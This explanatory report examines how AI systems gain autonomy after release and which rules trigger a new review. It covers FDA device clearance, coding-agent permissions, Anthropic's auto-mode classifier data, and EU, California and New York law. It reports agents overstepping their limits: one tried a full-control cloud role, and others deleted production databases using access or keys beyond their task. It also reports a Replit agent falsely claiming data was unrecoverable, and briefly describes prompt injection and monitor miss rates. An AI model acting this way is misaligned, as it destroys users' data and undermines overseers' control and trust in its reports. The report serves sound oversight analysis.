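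Two questions in the paper concern gradual change. One is what a device maker should do when an outside supplier updates the language model inside its product. The other is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with repeated tests against the original results. Lenz doubts the agency will, because it has suggested similar trade-offs before and been reluctant to make them.

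The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported scoring devices by how independently they act, but warned that a badly calibrated framework would delay patients' access. RAPS reported that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by November.

### The case for the route, and a test of it

The 510(k) route is quicker and cheaper than the alternatives. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k), $162,235 for a De Novo request and $540,783 for full approval. The trials for full approval usually cost far more than the fee. Delay also harms patients. Someone who would otherwise have no eye examination is better off with a program that finds 86 per cent of cases, and several competing programs are likely to reach more clinics than one.

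The route can also let later products build on earlier evidence. Makers of later eye-screening systems had to show that their own product worked, but they did not have to argue again about whether software could screen patients without a human reader, or invent a way to test it. This defence works where somebody tested the first device properly and the FDA made that test a condition for later ones, but not where the chain starts with an untested product from 1976.

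The existing studies count recalls or the presence of AI, so none of them shows whether the route fails for autonomy in particular. Researchers would need to record, for each device and its predicate, who reads the result, who decides and who acts. They could then count how often a device that removed a human step was cleared through an ordinary 510(k) without a clinical trial. If the FDA nearly always sent such devices to De Novo, as it did with IDx-DR, the worry would be mostly unfounded.

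Researchers would also need a better measure of harm than recalls. In the IDx-DR trial, 581 people received an all-clear, and 25 of them had the disease. Outside a trial, such patients may not see a specialist until their sight fails, and perhaps nobody will connect the loss with the software. Re-examining a random sample of people who got an all-clear would reveal misses, and doing this for each new system would show whether misses were becoming more common along the chain of approvals.

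## How autonomy grows in AI agents after release

A programmer can use a keyboard shortcut to let an AI agent work without anyone approving its actions, whereas a company must submit evidence to the FDA before its eye-screening software can work without a human reader. The shortcut doesn't change the model behind the agent, but it lets the agent do much more before anybody looks at its work.

### What an agent has besides its model

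A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, often called a harness, that carries out some of what the model writes. For example, the model might write a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness asks the user for approval if its settings require it, runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or someone stops it.

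The model's ability determines how good its requests are, but the agent's autonomy depends on what the harness will carry out, and for how long, before a person has to agree. At least seven things affect this, and all of them can change while the model stays the same.

| What the agent has | How it can grow without a new model |
|---|---|
| Tools | An administrator connects the agent to the company's email |
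| Permissions | A user clicks "don't ask again" |
| Approval prompts | An update replaces them with an automated check |
| Run length | A user gets into the habit of leaving the agent on overnight |
| Memory | A new feature lets the agent keep notes from one session to the next |
| Access to accounts | A developer leaves a password in a file that the agent can read |
| Other agents | An update lets the agent start helpers that work in parallel |

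These changes can matter more in combination. An agent is fairly safe if it has no email account or must ask before sending anything. If it has an account and doesn't have to ask, it could email every customer within hours. A reviewer who checked each setting separately might see no problem with either.

An agent can also try to use more access than anyone meant to give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the attempt.

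### Why ability is a poor guide to autonomy

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures ability as a "time horizon". It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that the agent has an even chance of completing. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

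METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 27-hour figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people. The test tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, and agents have done worse on messier work. The figure is also based on an even chance of success, which would be a low standard for most jobs that matter.

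The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that varying the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

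Even if we could measure an agent's ability perfectly, we would not know what people let it do. An agent with a 27-hour time horizon may need permission for every command, while a much weaker one may have the password to a company's database.

### How long agents run, and how often people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to study how much autonomy people allow agents in practice. In Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, they timed each "turn", which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat as the number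 of users doubled.

The rise was gradual, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the whole cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the tool, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. It sees a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them, noting that METR had credited Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of nearly five hours. The company warns against comparing that figure directly with the length of the longest turns, and the gap may well be smaller than it looks. If an agent works six times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that takes a person five hours in 50 minutes, which is close to the length of those turns.

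People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, which would explain part of the difference.

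Anthropic sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the true level of involvement is probably lower.

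### From prompts to automated checks

Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. A user who read every request would still approve nearly all of them, because most commands are harmless, so the high rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they gave plans more thought.

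By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking for permission. Some of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, since the program can do whatever its code specifies. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic then tested how well people review the prompts they do see. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

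The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the total to 943. The testers were working on a practice project, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers may be more careful with their own code. The testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of vigilance in real work, though the gap is so large that the classifier would probably still catch more than developers would.

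Anthropic widened the use of this check in stages. The company first offered it as a research preview, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. By then the company advised reviewing actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. The expansion was backed by tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After improvements, the share it missed fell from 12 per cent to 7.

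Better checks can still lead to more harm if people respond by delegating much more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In the experiment, the testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If longer runs led agents to attempt eight times as many dangerous commands, the classifier would let through about as many as the testers did.

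Anthropic's data on real sessions are more encouraging. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. The percentages also do not show whether total harm rose or fell.

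### Three deletions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing it. The agent deleted the production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had instructed it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but he recovered the data.

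The agent made two errors, the deletion and the false report about recovery. Letting it reach the live database from a development session was a product decision. The freeze and the instruction were only text for the model to follow, and nothing in the software enforced them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. That separation protects production data even if the model makes the same mistake again.

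The second case is disputed. In December 2025 a disruption hit an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

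Both accounts can be true. The access controls explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it picked deletion as the solution. An ordinary script deletes only what its author wrote it to delete. Amazon is right, though, that narrower access would have prevented the damage. By default Kiro asks before acting, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* said the company's AI tools received the same permissions as their operator, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

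In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus, deleted a start-up's production database and its backups, using access that nobody seems to have decided to grant (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). The agent was doing a routine job for the start-up, PocketOS, when it found an access key in the company's code and used it to reach the database. The agent's error was to use a key unrelated to its task, but people had left the key where the agent could read it, and the key also allowed it to delete the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, so even an attentive user could hardly have stopped it.

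### Why people let agents do more

Approval fatigue is the best-documented explanation. Each prompt takes a little attention and most turn out to be harmless, so people stop reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

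Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers fits this result well.

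An agent can prompt the user less often without its autonomy becoming more dangerous. Some products run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and ask only when it needs to go outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this cut prompts by 84 per cent, and says OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot work similarly. A correctly configured sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Clicking "always allow" also reduces prompts, but each click extends the agent's reach, often without the user keeping track.

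Rival products have adopted the same features, which also suggests competitive pressure. A coding agent that stops every few seconds is harder to sell than one that finishes the job, and Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more packages of code changes. Nobody appears to have measured how much this pressure matters compared with fatigue, and the two are hard to separate because companies are responding to the same tired users.

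People may also take a run of successes as proof of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had designed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage the rubber O-rings sealing them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded an O-ring. The engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the seal had enough margin, and flights continued. As more shuttles returned safely with eroded seals, engineers and managers came to accept erosion as a normal risk. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but managers overruled them. A joint failed and seven people died. Vaughan's main point was that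 the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules, but what counted as acceptable under those rules had gradually shifted.

An agent's clean record can mislead in the same way. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing serious damage in any session, a user still has about a 47 per cent chance of seeing none in 750 sessions, and might reasonably conclude that the prompts were a waste of time. Amazon's missing second approval looks like an exception to a normal safeguard, but the published accounts do not show whether earlier successes led to it. Vaughan's theory also fits an organisation with a stated standard better than a lone programmer who never had one.

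Comparisons with older automation are also used to justify giving agents more autonomy. In its defence, Amazon compared Kiro with any other developer tool, and its engineers reportedly gave the agent an operator's permissions, as if it were an extension of the person using it. Both comparisons treat the agent as something familiar. Anthropic compared auto mode with the "average user clicking through prompts", whose attention had already worn down. That comparison is a fair way to choose between two defaults, and the evidence favours auto mode, but it is a weak basis for deciding how much an agent should be able to do. Poor supervision of air-defence systems was a similarly weak standard for human control.

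### Whether the trust is earned

Anthropic interprets its February data more favourably. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the tool has become more reliable, it makes sense to supervise it less closely.

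The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this reading some support. About 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 77 per cent said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They were also more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. This looks like selective trust, but the respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

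The interruption rate is weaker evidence than it appears. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions keep the work on course, but most of them may not have prevented any damage. Anthropic also counted interruptions per turn, so if experienced users set longer turns with more actions, they may interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. Interrupting also can't prevent harm that happens within seconds, as the PocketOS case showed.

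Better data could show whether experienced users' trust in an agent is earned or whether they have gradually become less careful. Researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session, including those who stopped using the agent after an accident. With participants' consent, they could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in their projects and record whether each person caught them at the prompt, during the run, afterwards or never. If experienced users approve more actions automatically but still stop most of the planted ones before they would become irreversible, they have replaced one kind of oversight with a better one. If they miss more than beginners do, they trust the agent too much and don't watch it closely enough.

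Permission settings would provide a second way to tell earned trust from drift. Earned trust should depend on where the agent is working and its record there, so users would give it more freedom in a sandbox than on a production server and tighten their settings after a near miss. They would also be more careful for a while after a company replaced the model, since the new one would have no record with them. With drift, users would keep the same broad permissions from one project and one model to the next. The length of Claude Code's longest turns rose smoothly through several model releases, with no sign of added caution after each one, but that figure combines too many users and tasks to show which explanation is right.

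## Which changes to a deployed AI system trigger a new review

A company that sells a coding agent can usually let it run for longer, approve its own commands and log in to customers' accounts without being legally required to review the product again. The rules in force in late 2026 mostly require a review of a new model, or of a change to a system that the law already classes as high-risk. The main exception is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, under which new tools can be a reason to repeat a risk assessment, though the company does the assessment itself. None of these rules requires an outside authority to approve a coding agent.

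### When a high-risk system counts as new

The EU AI Act has the most detailed test. A high-risk system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change to a system already on the market that its provider, the company responsible for it, did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

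The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so removing an approval step can be a substantial modification even if the model stays the same. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Its paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists new tools, different oversight arrangements and changes to the program around the model among the things that can alter a system's risk. As written, the EU definition of substantial modification covers changes to permissions better than most rules do.

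The paper's main example is software that a retailer uses to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the personnel department also started using it to judge existing staff for promotion, fed it attendance records and added analysis of video recordings, that would probably be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as using the software for every vacancy, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the score needed to make the shortlist. Lowering the score only requires changing a setting in the vendor's interface, but it affects who gets an interview.

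Under the AI Act, a provider can avoid a new assessment by including the planned change in the first one. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products, so perhaps nobody outside the company has seen the plan. The FDA allows similar change plans for medical software, but it reads them. CERRE points out that providers under the AI Act also choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A company that expects its agent to become more independent has a reason to describe a very independent agent at the start, just as an armed service has reason to seek broad approval under the Pentagon's directive.

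The Act is less clear about small changes that accumulate. Its test depends on how "a change" affects compliance, so a recruitment tool that loses a little accuracy at each retraining might never meet it, like the drone whose patrol area grew by a tenth at each update. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the most powerful models, could consider checking periodically whether such updates add up. The Act therefore probably does not already require these checks.

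A similar problem arises when one system relies on another's output. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program rates how risky an operation is for each patient, and a second uses that rating to decide how soon to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under an approved plan. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the unchanged alarm program may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, but the hospital's care has become less safe.

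*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts during use cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its provider cannot trace that drift. If that is right, such agents are unlawful in high-risk uses whether or not any single change is large enough to trigger a new review. A regulator would still have to find the drift, which the provider, by assumption, cannot document.

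### Agents that become high-risk by doing more

All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and ordinary programming is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents because its existing definitions cover them, and the Commission's thinking about them is still preliminary. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to check.

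An agent can become high-risk when its purpose changes. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. An office assistant that a company gives to all its staff is a harder case. People in the personnel department may use it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. If the assistant's maker later adds planning and access to files, the assistant might rank the candidates by itself while carrying out a broader request such as "prepare for Thursday's interviews", even though nobody has decided to deploy a recruitment system. CERRE finds the Act poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

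Draft Commission guidelines may help. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they would extend the high-risk rules to linked agents that coordinate their actions, when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not final, and they would still depend on someone noticing what the agents are doing.

Autonomy can also remove an exemption. A provider may class a system as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work, such as converting CVs into a common format. An agent that also rejects applicants does more than preparatory work. The provider must document its initial classification, which an authority can later overrule. If a year of updates takes the agent from formatting CVs to rejecting applicants, that document may no longer describe the system in use.

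### Systems and models already on sale

Under Article 111, the Act's transition clause, an older system loses its exemption only if its design changes significantly after the high-risk duties start. For stand-alone systems, those duties start on 2 December 2027. A company could sell a recruitment agent in 2026 that needs a recruiter's consent to reject anyone, remove that requirement in November 2027, and keep the exemption. If it removed the requirement in January 2028, it would probably lose the exemption.

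That assumes the removal counts as a change in design. The Act's original explanatory text suggests that it does, because it treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But if the software always had a switch for automatic rejection and a customer turns it on in 2028, the provider can argue that the design has not changed. A coding agent with a similar switch raises the same question of whether the customer changed the design or only used a setting the provider had built in.

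General-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2027, a deadline the 2026 amendment did not change. Newer models must already comply, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Commission never treats a model as new because its own developer kept training it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that all development after the large first training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, including development after release. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, for the most powerful models, keep managing the risks. But an update has to be significant on some other ground to trigger a new review of the whole model.

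Under the European Commission's threshold, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional and limits the modifying company's duties to the modification. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵, the amount above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Few companies that build agents train anything on that scale.

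The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is a very poor proxy for autonomy, because a business can connect a model to its email, give it a password and switch off its approval prompts without using any training compute, and so without getting any closer to the threshold.

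### The EU code of practice

The safety chapter of the code applies to models with systemic risk, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and send the AI Office a report on the model. Afterwards, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, which it can define by elapsed time, training compute, wider user access or changed "affordances". Affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as use tools or reach the internet.

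Under the code, a signatory must update its report when it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For example, further training, additional tools or more computing power at the time of use may have materially changed the model's capabilities, or other companies may have begun to build the model into their products in materially different ways. If the signatory makes a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. The code also lists tools and the degree of human oversight among the sources of risk that a developer must consider.

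A change in permissions can trigger a new assessment even if the model stays the same. The developer decides which changes are material, so a company could make a series of small changes without a new assessment. A second rule limits this by requiring signatories to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Changes are measured against the last report, so those that were each too small to mention should appear together within six months.

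The reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show another way that it meets the Act's duties. Autonomy can affect those duties even before a model is updated, because the European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

### California and New York

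California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

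The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A company could write in its framework that a large increase in tools or permissions counts, and it would then be bound by that, because the law requires developers to comply with what they publish. But the phrase refers to a version of the model. If a company lets its coding agent act without asking for permission but does not change the model, the natural reading is that it does not need a new report.

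Two of California's other duties do not depend on a release. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent deleting a start-up's database, as one did to PocketOS in April 2026, would almost certainly not qualify.

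New York's RAISE Act adds little on this point. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law, and the amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The duty to publish before release again covers new and substantially modified models, so it is also unclear whether a change in permissions would trigger it.

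Neither state decides whether a model may be released. Even a company that triggers every clause in both laws can release its model after publishing its reasoning.

### What the companies' own frameworks respond to

Two of the leading companies once had rules that required new testing after enough changes to a model had accumulated, though neither kept its rule in its original form. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment once a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, reached four times that of the last model assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both rules tracked progress in the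 model, so giving it a new password would not have triggered a test, but they did prevent a long run of small updates from going untested.

Anthropic now reviews its models mainly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model affects the last report's conclusions. Scheduled reports are useful for tracking autonomy creep because they can cover how people use a model as well as the model itself. The August 2026 report covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

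A report can also go out of date. METR, the group that measures AI time horizons, reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) stresses that its conclusions apply to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The review also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. A company that watches for complete automation may pay too little attention to the months in which AI gradually takes over more of the work.

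Events later in the year supported this. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR then examined internal data and estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with research. These are different measures, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But METR also reviewed the August report in November and found that it had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Its scheduled review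 three months earlier had reached a milder conclusion.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to covering permissions. It applies to new frontier models and to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include agents that considerably extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and important changes in how the company deploys an existing model. A significant new feature can be such a change if the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. Automatic approval could qualify under that wording, though OpenAI decides whether the old assessment still applies. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so parts of the framework may have changed.

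In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI added reviews at each stage of a model's life, with one before the model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI also now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. The immediate background was an incident in September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model obtained limited internet access. The new reviews depend on who can use the model, and the last comes before public release, so an agent that gains internet access a year after release does not trigger another review of this kind. However, a separate document that OpenAI wrote to match the Californian law and the EU code uses monitoring after release as one source for risk assessments.

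Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, under the framework it revised in September 2025. It reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A product team that gives the same model more permissions could argue that neither its capabilities nor its performance has changed. That argument is weak if new tools let the model do something it previously couldn't, but quite strong if the change only removes the need for a person's approval.

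### A coding agent over one year

In January, a hypothetical coding agent works for ten minutes at a time, asks before each command and cannot reach the internet. The large AI company that sells it also trains its model. The company has signed the EU code, and both state laws apply. Over the year, the company makes the seven changes in the table, about one every seven weeks.

The first column of answers shows what the EU AI Act would require if the agent did high-risk work, such as handling job applications. The agent in the example is an ordinary coding agent and does no such work, so its entries in that column would all be "no". Each "perhaps" in the column also applies only if the provider did not plan the change in its first assessment.

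| Change | EU AI Act, if high-risk | EU code of practice | California and New York | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs last six hours | Perhaps, if compliance is "affected" | Perhaps, as more computing power in use | No, same model | Unlikely |
| Automatic approval | Probably, as human oversight is a requirement | Perhaps, as a material change in use | No, same model | Perhaps, as a significant new feature |
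| Internet access | Perhaps, if it weakens cybersecurity | Probably, as an additional tool | Unclear, "substantially modified" is undefined | Perhaps, as a significant new feature |
| Account credentials | Perhaps, if it weakens cybersecurity | Perhaps, as a material change in integration | No, same model | Unlikely |
| Memory between sessions | Perhaps, if behaviour becomes less predictable | Perhaps, if capabilities change materially | No, same model | Unlikely |
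| Sub-agents | Perhaps, if people can no longer oversee them | Perhaps, as tools or computing power | Unclear, as for internet access | Perhaps, if the agent can do much more |
| New model | Perhaps not, if planned | Yes, before release | Yes, as a "new frontier model" | Yes, before release |

Only the new model is certain to trigger a review of this agent, and it triggers nearly all the reviews at once. By then the agent can work for six hours without asking anyone, with a customer's passwords and a team of helpers. In January, a person would usually have seen a mistake within ten minutes. Most of that difference came from the first six changes.

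The code is the only one of these rules that would probably require action before the new model arrived. Internet access is a likely trigger, and the six-monthly update should then also describe the longer runs and automatic approval. California might get a new report at the same point if such changes counted under the company's published framework. Under OpenAI's framework, the outcome would depend largely on whether staff judged automatic approval and account credentials together or one at a time.

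The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, might also cover the agent. It applies to software products and has a similar definition of substantial modification. CERRE describes draft guidance under which it matters whether an update opens new routes for an attacker or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful. Adding internet access and stored passwords does both, because a malicious web page could instruct the agent to misuse a customer's account. However, the Act is about security, so it may not cover harm that an agent causes without an attacker, such as deleting a database.

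The table also assumes that the company makes every change. But a customer might turn on automatic approval, which the company offers as an option, or a developer might leave a password in a file when the company's agent can read any file. In both cases the company's product has not changed since its last review, so a rule based on the company's own modifications would not trigger a new one.

### Whether new models come often enough

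The best argument against reviewing each change separately is that companies replace frontier models often. If a company replaces its model every four months and tests each new one inside its current agent, with the current tools and permissions, no change to the agent waits more than four months for a review, and the average wait is about two. In the example, this schedule would have brought the first changes under review by April and the next ones by August. A separate review of every new setting would cost more and might teach engineers to treat reviews as paperwork.

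The periodic reports strengthen the argument. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of them but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed a good deal in the August document that it had no obligation to, some of it alarming. A company that looks at all its models twice a year has a fair chance of noticing large changes in how people use them.

But a review of a model can overlook the systems around it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that a gap in one of the classifiers Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic releases new models every few months, so several must have been reviewed during that time. If reviewers can miss a fault in a safeguard for that long, they can also miss a permission that a product team has widened.

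The baseline for comparison may also change with the product. A tester checking whether the new model is riskier than the old one will usually run both in the current version of the agent, with internet access and automatic approval, so the test shows only what the new model adds. To see how much autonomy the agent has gained, the tester would have to include January's version, with its ten-minute runs and approval prompts. None of the laws or frameworks described here clearly requires that.

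Frequent model reviews help least when one company trains the model and another builds the agent. Suppose a firm with thirty employees sells a bookkeeping agent that runs on another company's model. In March it gives the agent access to clients' bank accounts, and in June it lets the agent pay invoices without approval. The firm has trained nothing, so it is far below the Commission's compute threshold. It is not a frontier developer under California or New York law. Bookkeeping is not a high-risk use in the EU, the code of practice binds only the model's developer, and the firm has no safety framework of its own.

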